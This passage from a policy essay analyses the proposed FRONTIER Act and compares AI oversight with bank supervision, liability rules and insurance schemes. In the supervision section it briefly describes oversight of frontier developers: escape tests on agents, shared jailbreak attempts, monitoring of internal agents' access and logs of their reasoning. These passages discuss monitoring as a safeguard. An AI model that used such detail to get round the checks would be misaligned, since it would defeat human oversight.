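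The top tier's duties might also start very late. They begin a year after officials license the first verifier with room for a client, or 90 days after a developer enters the tier, whichever is later. Officials have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence. If they never issue one, the largest developers have no more duties than developers in the middle tier. Britain's regime for critical technology suppliers has the same weakness.

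These officials would work for a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the website LessWrong, points out that the position is established only by a single line in the bill's definitions, although the Under Secretary must write most of the rules. The registration fees would pay only for the register, so Congress would have to fund everything else.

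### Fines that do not grow

For most violations, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million a day in every tier. At that rate, a single violation would use up a start-up's $50 million budget in 50 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $365 million over a full year, or about 0.7% of its revenue.

A large developer that fails to register faces a fine of only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The fines don't increase with a developer's size, even though the duties do. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance, which the largest companies would probably take more seriously than a fine. A simple improvement would be to set the maximum fine as a share of revenue, with a fixed minimum for developers that earn very little.

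### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover all three tiers, which is sensible because a start-up's model could be as dangerous as a much larger company's.

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. It then has ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.

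A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must replace it with a final order that sets out the facts in writing. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the latest facts.

Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on 1 March and requests a hearing on 11 March. The Secretary must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order expires on 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 15 April, the restrictions can continue until 14 July without a renewal.

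Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, a developer could lose six weeks of sales without any judge considering whether the facts justified the order. The bill limits this risk by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts. Still, some delay in judicial review is justified, because a developer could otherwise use a court case to keep running the model while the danger grew.

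An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them evade it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can lead to ten years in prison. An order cannot recall weights already published, however.

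The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised bans and leaves the decision to one member of the Cabinet, who can issue or refuse an order without the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary would know far more about very large developers than about start-ups. A very large developer's verifier must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary within 72 hours. A start-up has no verifier, auditor or framework, so unless it reports an incident itself, the Secretary may have to rely on a tip from an employee.

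Such an employee would be taking a risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, notes that the June draft protected whistleblowers across the industry but that the July bill omits this protection. The bill still lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. Restoring the protection would help most in the bottom tier, where officials have few other sources of information.

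### Existing state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, use the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Both reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report most critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. New York also places its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator.

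Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups it with the California and New York laws as statutes that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace.

The federal bill's middle tier and California's upper tier would cover somewhat different developers. A laboratory with $40 million of annual revenue that has spent $1.5 billion on AI development in three years would count as large only under the federal bill. A company with $600 million of annual revenue and only $700 million of such spending would be large in California but in the bottom tier federally. If the federal bill replaced California's law, that company would no longer have to publish a safety framework.

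The bill would override state law on three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised this narrower approach and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. AVERI has an interest in a law that requires audits, but the override covers fewer subjects than critics of the June draft had feared. However, it has no end date, while the override in the June draft would have lasted three years.

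The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these three areas, but a state might argue that a law already in force is not new. The sponsors plainly intend to displace existing laws, so Congress should say so in the bill. California's protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive either way, because employment protection is not one of the three areas.

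### Classifying four developers

The following companies are invented. Each has a different combination of compute, money and reach.

| Developer | Largest model's training compute | Revenue, 36 months | AI development spending, 36 months | Federal tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 1.1 × 10^26 | $20 million | $300 million | Frontier developer |
| Open-weight laboratory | 4 × 10^26 | $40 million | $2.5 billion | Frontier developer |
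| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^27 | $60 billion | $70 billion | Very large |
| Chatbot company with 50 million users | 6 × 10^25 | $900 million | $1.2 billion | None |

The start-up's classification is reasonable. The start-up has to publish a report when it releases its model and to report serious incidents, which should cost it little. The main weakness is that nobody has to check the model for dangerous abilities.

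The open-weight laboratory falls below the middle tier because its revenue is about $10 million too low. It has the same duties as the start-up, although it has spent more than eight times as much and used almost four times as much compute on one model. If it earned that much more from consulting, it would need a framework, an audit and a registration, even though its models would be no more dangerous.

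Laboratories that give away their weights often have little revenue, so the revenue test favours developers whose safety failures are hardest to reverse. The test can spare research groups that cannot pay for audits, but a laboratory that has spent $2.5 billion in three years can afford one.

The established laboratory is far above both thresholds for the top tier, so a dispute over its accounts wouldn't change its placement. It gets the full set of duties, and a verifier monitors its internal models as well as the ones it sells.

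The chatbot company meets both money tests for the middle tier, but those tests apply only to frontier developers. Its model used 60% of the compute needed to count as one, so the company has no duties under the bill, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against its model. That may be acceptable for weapons and cyberattacks if the model is well behind the frontier. It would be a serious gap if the company had found an unusually efficient way to train.

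The chatbot company's status could change if it built its product on the open-weight laboratory's model. The compute total includes the "original training run" as well as any later fine-tuning. If this includes the laboratory's training run, the company would have a model above 10^26 operations, and its revenue and spending would put it directly into the middle tier. The rule could also be read to count only the compute that the company itself used, in which case its status would not change.

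The broad reading also creates a problem, because a university group that spent $10,000 fine-tuning the same weights would become a frontier developer and would have 72 hours to report an incident. Congress could avoid this by counting the original training run only when a company's own fine-tuning exceeds some minimum amount, or when the company offers the modified model to a large number of people.

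Other rules would divide the four differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would cover the established laboratory, and the open-weight one if it had spent at least that much in the last year. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover all four, including a start-up with only $20 million of revenue.

### Faults in the tiers

The worst fault is that a developer must cross both the revenue line and the spending line to move up a tier. A laboratory could raise $30 billion from investors, spend $20 billion on training in three years, sell nothing, and remain in the bottom tier. It would not have to publish a framework or tell officials anything about its internal use of models unless an incident occurred. This gets the safety priorities backwards, because such a laboratory may have more advanced models than its competitors and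 fewer outsiders examining them.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a large company's AI activity, since it includes sales from other businesses such as retail or advertising. It would be better to base the tier on spending alone for duties that concern catastrophic risk. Congress could still exempt non-profit research groups by name, or help them pay for audits, without exempting every laboratory that has not yet sold a product.

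The bill counts only past spending. Suppose a newcomer spends $1 billion in its first year, $3 billion in its second and $12 billion in its third, at a steady rate within each year. Its total spending reaches $10 billion about halfway through the third year, and it then has another 90 days before the verifier's work must begin. By then it may have released several frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger includes planned spending for this reason.

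Another fault is that the Under Secretary, who must review the lines at least every two years, may raise them but not lower them. This restriction has a plausible purpose, since it prevents an agency from extending expensive duties to smaller companies without a vote in Congress. Officials may also need to raise the compute line as chips become cheaper.

More efficient training can make a lower threshold necessary. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider gains in efficiency but does not allow the threshold to be lowered in response. If officials raised it by mistake, they might even need Congress to restore it. Unlike the European Commission, they also cannot add an individual developer that is dangerous but falls below the threshold. Letting officials lower the threshold, with a short period in which Congress could object, would address most of the worry about an agency extending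 its own reach.

Sudden jumps in duties are a smaller problem, at least for now. A bank that moves up one G-SIB bucket usually needs only a little more capital. But an AI developer that already has enough revenue and whose spending rises from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion must take on a verifier and give it access to its internal systems. To stay below the threshold, the developer might try to classify some training costs as customer service. Spending on security and evaluation also counts, so it could even avoid the new duties by cutting work the law is meant to encourage.

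Most leading developers are too far above the top threshold for such tricks to help, so the threshold matters more to companies approaching it. Congress could leave security and evaluation out of the total, and phase in the verifier's work over a year for companies new to the tier. Emergency orders and incident reporting should apply immediately, because their value does not depend on how long a company has been large.

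The definition of an affiliate also needs correcting, because it covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. Read literally, it might exclude a parent that owns a laboratory directly but include one that owns it through a holding company. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but a developer near a threshold would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

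The bill has no measure of reach. This is defensible for a law about catastrophes, but it means that a developer gets no extra duties when hundreds of hospitals rely on it, and no developer has to report an outage.

Requiring developers to meet a user threshold on top of the existing tests would exempt even more of them. A separate tier for service failures could instead depend on how many critical organisations would struggle to operate without a developer's models. Companies in that tier would have to report outages, warn customers before withdrawing a model, and help them test a replacement. The chatbot company might belong there if businesses depended on it, even if its model used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

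## Supervising the top tier more closely

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would assess each very large developer at least once every six months. Government officials supervise the largest banks much more closely, and may work on a single bank all year.

The Federal Reserve supervises larger banks more closely. American banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets count as regional, and those with $100 billion or more count as large. The eight American G-SIBs have their own supervisory programme.

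### How officials watch the largest banks

A regional bank has one official as its main contact, but a large bank has a dedicated team. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight most important banking groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong essay that applies this model to AI. People who study one bank for years learn how its systems work and which managers to ask about them. They don't have to be based in its offices. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations staff in banks permanently, but British supervisors tend not to.

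A team for an AI developer would need security specialists, people who can test models, and someone who can read the accounts. It would also need the right to question employees at any level. The essay suggests that the team could mostly work remotely but examine a model's internal workings at the developer's site, because a government copy of the weights would give thieves a second target.

Large banks also send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They meet managers regularly and ask how they became comfortable with a particular decision. An AI developer could report each week how many agents it runs internally, what they can reach, and how often its monitoring systems raise an alarm. Weekly reports would matter in an emergency, because a quarterly summary might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face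 break-in until weeks after it ended.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes that, as a general rule, supervisors see whatever evidence the developer's own safety team relies on, or should rely on. That includes logs of what models do, the reasoning they write out as they work, and versions of the models without the usual safeguards. Supervisors might need the training data if they suspected someone had tampered with it. They would probably not need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

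In a horizontal examination, officials put the same questions to several banks at once. The Federal Reserve examines large banks' capital, liquidity and cybersecurity this way every year. An AI supervisor could give every developer's agents the same escape test, or try one new jailbreak on all their models. This is the best way to find weaknesses that developers share, but officials would need equivalent access at each company and would have to keep each company's secrets from the others.

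When examiners find a problem, they can simply mention it to managers or issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that the bank must deal with by a set date. The bank writes a plan, and supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank falls behind, supervisors can take stronger steps, which *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023) describes in detail. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for AI.

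| Step at a bank | Possible step at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Examiners raise a concern in a meeting | Ask why a safety test left out the newest model |
| Matter requiring attention | Require full records of internal agents' actions within 90 days |
| Matter requiring *immediate* attention | Tell the developer to cut agents off from the internet until it fixes their isolation |
| Lower rating, which can block mergers and new activities | Bar wider internal use of new models |
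| Memorandum of understanding, a private written agreement | Agree a programme of repairs with monthly checks |
| Public order or fine | Order the developer to withdraw a model, or fine it |

Secrecy is useful here because news of a developer's weak security would show attackers where to look, much as news of a bank's weak liquidity could start a run. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether supervisors are doing their job.

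### Why supervisors have discretion

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills of the research group GovAI considers when a government should trust officials with so much discretion. Wills defines supervision as officials' power to gather information that a company has not published and their power to decide for themselves how to act on it. Each power needs the other, because officials who may ask for any document have to choose which ones to request, and officials who could not act on what they read would be unable to stop a disaster they saw developing.

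Discretion is most useful when nobody can yet write a good rule. A rule written in 2023 would probably have required developers to test chatbots before release and left out agents working inside the company. Supervisors with discretion could have examined those agents without waiting for a new law.

Wills would use supervision only if it meets three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters enough to outweigh the risks of discretion, and supervision can achieve it. There is a good case that preventing catastrophic safety failures meets the first two. Preventing ordinary outages probably fails the first, since requiring developers to report them and help customers switch might be enough. AI supervision looks weakest on the third condition, which depends on the officials.

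The law would forbid an AI developer to do certain things, such as train a model above a set amount of compute, unless it accepted supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of the paper, Wills describes how officials could start gently, with regular reports and advice that spreads good safety practices between developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Officials would also learn about new abilities that a company had not announced.

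Wills concedes that the same powers could do harm. Officials might treat companies arbitrarily, block useful products, or go easy on an industry that could later hire them. Companies may not know how to comply. The supervisor's remit could spread to problems that other regulators handle better, and its files would attract hackers. Wills answers that a government can limit these dangers by defining the remit clearly, securing the information and hiring well. I would also require the supervisor to publish each year, without naming companies, how many findings it had issued and how long each had stayed open.

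*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI be "safe and secure", rather than rules that prescribe, for example, one particular test. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues also recommend having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers meet the principles, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

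Without close oversight, each developer would interpret a principle however it wanted. Schuett and colleagues also say their advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can handle some uncertainty about what the law requires. A company with a large legal department can handle that uncertainty much more easily than a start-up can. This is a good reason to use broad principles and close supervision in the top tier, and a few clear rules below it.

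### Evidence that attention makes banks safer

Measuring whether supervision works is hard because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. Banks with poor ratings get two to three times as many supervisory hours as highly rated ones, so a simple comparison could make it look as if supervision causes trouble.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the fact that two similar banks can get very different amounts of supervisory attention because of where they have their headquarters. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913, and each district's Reserve Bank concentrates on its own largest banks. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, but the largest in the St Louis district had only $26 billion. A $20 billion bank could therefore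 be near the top of the list in St Louis and far down it in New York.

To check this, Hirtle and colleagues used supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014. Their model can be written in simplified form as:

log(hours) = effect of the bank's characteristics + effect of the date + extra for a top-ranked bank + unexplained variation

Top-ranked banks got more than twice as many supervisory hours as would be expected from their characteristics alone, which include size, complexity, recent performance and the supervisors' own confidential rating. A bank counts as top-ranked if it is among the five largest in its district or its assets are within 25% of the fifth-largest bank's.

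Hirtle and colleagues then matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts that were not near the top. The share of troubled loans was roughly 15–25% lower at the top-ranked banks, and their earnings were steadier. The difference in risk was larger in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. But the top-ranked banks were no less profitable, and their loans and assets did not grow significantly more slowly.

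They estimate that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings. They calculate that this lowered the risk of failure as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. If that is even roughly right, additional supervision costs far less than the shareholders' money it can replace.

Both groups of banks were subject to broadly the same regulations, so this is good evidence that supervision has an effect separate from regulation. It is less clear what made the difference. The records measure supervisors' hours but not the quality of their work, and a leading bank in a small district might also take fewer risks because it has less competition. The comparison excluded the very largest banks because no bank outside the top ranks was similar to them. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, which is itself a supervisor, though the study later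 passed review at a leading journal, which published it in 2020 (Hirtle et al.).

The result doesn't transfer easily to AI. Bank examiners have generations of experience with bad loans and can count them afterwards. An AI supervisor would have neither advantage, so extra hours of supervision might achieve much less at first.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how supervision by size can go wrong. Its customers were concentrated in technology, and most of their deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the bank put much of this money into long-term securities while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the securities lost value, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits.

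In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, and that July the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve estimated that this change delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. From 2017 to 2019, supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank each year even as it grew rapidly. Its assets then roughly tripled in 2020 and 2021, to more than $200 billion.

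| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moves into large-bank supervision after passing $100 billion |
| March 2021 | Local supervisors request 12 more staff, for a team of 20 |
| June 2021 | The Federal Reserve Board's staff approve the request |
| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings about liquidity |
| May 2022 | It issues urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit |
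| August 2022 | It gives its first ratings and judges the bank's governance deficient |
| December 2022 | It warns senior officials that customers have withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

Supervisors had rated the bank "satisfactory" overall every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity "strong". The new team considered a lower rating for governance in autumn 2021, but officials decided they lacked the evidence to overturn a favourable rating from a few months earlier. After the downgrade in August 2022, they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, which was still a draft when the bank failed.

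The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and did not do enough to make it fix the ones they found. Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, also blamed earlier leaders for lowering standards and encouraging a less assertive approach. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* is sceptical of blaming the 2018 reforms, and gives more weight to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises.

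Newell, a lawyer linked to a banking industry group, told Congress that the supervisors had been "plenty assertive" about the wrong things. The bank's open findings partly support this. It had 31 when it closed, not counting consumer matters. By my count, 13 concerned technology, data or information security, and six concerned liquidity. Only one was about how the bank modelled interest rate risk, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the failure.

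Supervisors issued the six liquidity findings 16 months before the collapse but did not press them hard enough, which counts against Newell's account. The two explanations are also more similar than they sound, because the Federal Reserve itself admitted that supervision had focused too much on whether the bank met requirements and too little on the underlying risks. Its staff acknowledged that they wrote the review in about six weeks and with hindsight, but the fact that a long list of findings did not save the bank does not depend on anything discovered later.

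An AI supervisor could easily make the same mistake by spending a year on the wording of a developer's safety framework while the developer's agents had more access than anyone realised. The LessWrong essay recommends that supervisors begin with the developer's process for managing risk and investigate further when something looks wrong. After the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, I think supervisors should run some tests of their own from the start.

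### Developers that grow quickly

Officials found the change in supervision so abrupt that they called it a "cliff effect". They had no plan for moving the bank between tiers and assembled the new team only after the bank had crossed the threshold. They had also held back as the bank approached $100 billion, partly because senior policymakers did not want them to apply the stricter requirements early.

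The Federal Reserve has since suggested an "entrance exam" for banks that are growing quickly towards a stricter tier, along with a written plan for the move. It also suggested treating rapid growth as a warning sign in itself.

AI developers can grow much faster than banks. Silicon Valley Bank got its first ratings under the stricter system 18 months after it crossed the line. Suppose a developer's spending triples every year. In 18 months it would grow by:

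3^1.5 ≈ 5.2 times

The developer would then be about five times as large at its first full assessment as when it crossed the threshold. If officials needed 18 months to prepare, they would have to start when the developer had reached about a fifth of the threshold. Starting at half the threshold would give them less than eight months.

A better solution is to prepare faster. The supervisor could keep a small team ready for newcomers and give it access to any developer likely to reach the top tier within a year. The statute should explicitly allow this, so that nobody can accuse officials of applying the rules early. The most expensive duties could still wait until the developer reached that tier.

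### Who could supervise AI developers

The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. A supervisor needs this kind of access, but CAISI gets it through voluntary agreements.

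CAISI also has a very small operating budget, which the think tank IFP puts at $15 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Obernolte has said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

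CAISI's leadership is unsettled too. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, ABC News described CAISI as tiny, with no permanent leader, and said that it had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

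A House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would partly protect CAISI from political pressure and might help it attract staff, although the extra funding would be small.

The US government already intervenes without a proper supervisor, which leaves developers with the uncertainty of supervision and few of its benefits. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

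Britain's AI Security Institute is stronger technically. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and it pays specialists well above normal civil service rates, though much less than a leading developer would. But it has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but limited staff. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act as adopted can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. From August 2026 the Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled policy and support for European AI companies, and EU pay scales make it hard to compete for researchers.

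No public body therefore combines the legal powers, specialist staff and independence that the largest banks' supervisors have. Money is probably the easiest part to fix. If five developers each had a team of 20, and each person cost $400,000 a year including overheads, the total would be:

5 × 20 × $400,000 = $40 million a year

That is more than two and a half times CAISI's budget, but only $8 million per developer. Financial supervisors usually charge the firms they oversee, and an $8 million fee would be 0.02% of a $40 billion annual compute budget. Testing equipment would cost extra. Hiring 100 suitable people would be much harder than paying for them, although Wills thinks some would accept lower pay in return for real authority and the chance to serve the public.

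A shortage of staff can also make a strong law ineffective. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI should evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore delay almost no releases. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

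### Whether private verifiers can stand in

Private verifiers could hire faster than a government and pay market salaries. Several could try different methods, and a legislator could find out which worked best. But developers would choose and pay them, and hardly any suitable firms exist yet. Khan argues that for about five leading laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry.

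ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework and judging whether that framework is good enough. It would let private firms help with the checking but always reserve the judgment for officials. Policy Gradients points out that the FRONTIER Act would leave that judgment to private verifiers for the very largest developers.

I think ARI is right about this. Judging a framework adequate means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and a private firm has no special authority to decide that. A verifier that works for one developer is also in a poor position to notice that five developers share a weakness, and it cannot order anyone to stop.

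ARI would introduce private verifiers in three phases. At first, officials would do all the examinations. Once enough qualified firms existed, each developer would be examined by both officials and a verifier of its choice. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while officials continued to do some examinations. Fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend on one developer for too much of its income.

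The difficulty is that this plan begins with the government examiners who are missing. If Congress passed a law tomorrow, private verifiers might have to do much of the early testing whatever the statute's authors preferred. Officials could still repeat some of it. If a verifier wrongly passed ten tests in a year, and officials repeated a random fifth of all its tests and did them well, their chance of finding at least one mistake would be about 89%:

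1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

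## Requiring buffers of money, testing and time

Even a well-staffed supervisor will miss some problems. A buffer is a reserve above the legal minimum that absorbs the resulting loss or error. Banks hold buffers of capital, and global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) must hold more than other banks. Some proposals would require AI developers to hold money in reserve, while others would require extra testing, tighter isolation or a delay before wider use.

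The right buffer depends on the failure. If investors stop funding a developer, cash keeps its models running while customers look for alternatives. Cash does less in a service failure, because a hospital whose model goes wrong needs a replacement that day. Delaying updates for most customers would help more. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a model, and the developer sends each update to ten of them a day before the others. A bad update that causes trouble within a day would then disrupt ten hospitals instead of 1,000. Urgent security fixes would need an exception. In a safety failure, money can compensate the victims, but only testing, isolation and delay can directly prevent the harm.

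### Reserves of money

A capital reserve can pay for anything, so legislators would have to decide whether it is for keeping the developer in business or for compensating people its models harm. Money spent on the first is not available for the second. Suppose a developer has to keep $6 billion in reserve, and it loses $2 billion a quarter after its investors leave. If the law lets it spend the reserve, it can operate for another nine months, but if one of its models causes a disaster in the tenth month, nothing is left for the victims.

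Some developers could pay for a disaster without any special reserve. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion bill, roughly the most that any company can cover with commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, and their victims would get only part of what they were owed. The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors would put in more money after the disaster.

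These judgments are based on figures from 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. Revenue has since grown more than tenfold, but Anthropic's costs have also risen sharply, and revenue already committed to data centres cannot be used to compensate anyone.

A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm, because bankruptcy limits what its owners can lose. A rule that required reserves only from the largest companies would therefore miss the developers for which this problem is worst.

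### Who has to pay

Reserves and insurance compensate outsiders only if the law makes the developer liable. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when there is no settled standard of care for AI development.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would remove that burden. A developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be liable for catastrophic harm from its models even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Catastrophic harm would include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published its weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

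Victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. This would help if a poor laboratory had fine-tuned a rich one's model, but not if the only developer responsible was poor. The bill does not require anyone to have insurance or reserves.

An Illinois proposal, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a Democrat in the U.S. House has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers. The EU withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

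### What insurers will sell

Insurance would give victims a second source of money, but very little cover is available. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) puts the limits on specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

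Insurers are removing AI from ordinary business policies. More than 60 filed for such exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. One reason is that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. Another is that a single defect in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance works by pooling losses that happen at different times, as house fires usually do, but a faulty update would hit every customer in the same week.

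Customers therefore bear much of the cost of a service failure. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital that paid $200,000 a year and lost $5 million in an outage could recover at most 4% of its loss. A supervisor could raise that limit for critical organisations, but a developer would then need a much larger reserve, because all those organisations might claim at once.

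Trout compares two ways a government could make insurance compulsory. A broad, shallow mandate would require many developers and businesses to buy about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive moves money from one part of a company to another, so no outsider has a reason to inspect the company's safety.

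Trout prefers a mandate that would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, for at least $2 billion and only for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and cover from captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not count.

The obstacle is that nobody may sell such a policy. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover for a few hundred million dollars to cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year, and the supply to fail much beyond $500 million. Nuclear plants show how high that price is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor:

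$1.1 million ÷ $500 million ≈ 0.2% a year

At the top AI rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. That is half a percent of a $40 billion compute budget, but far more than most start-ups could pay.

To fill the gap, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, adds that a mutual could enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

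Whether insurers make their customers safer depends on the industry. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on the results. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS's summary of *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), cyber insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

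A single insurer for five AI developers would resemble the nuclear case more closely, since it could afford to study each customer and would have no rival to undercut it. But nuclear plants also have a powerful public regulator, so their record does not show what an insurer could achieve without one.

### Sharing losses, as nuclear plants do

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines insurance with a promise by every large American reactor to help pay for an accident at any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then pay up to $158 million for each reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if that is not enough:

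95 × $158 million ≈ $15.0 billion
$15.0 billion + 5% + $0.5 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

The owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, which keeps the scheme cheap. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount could take over six years.

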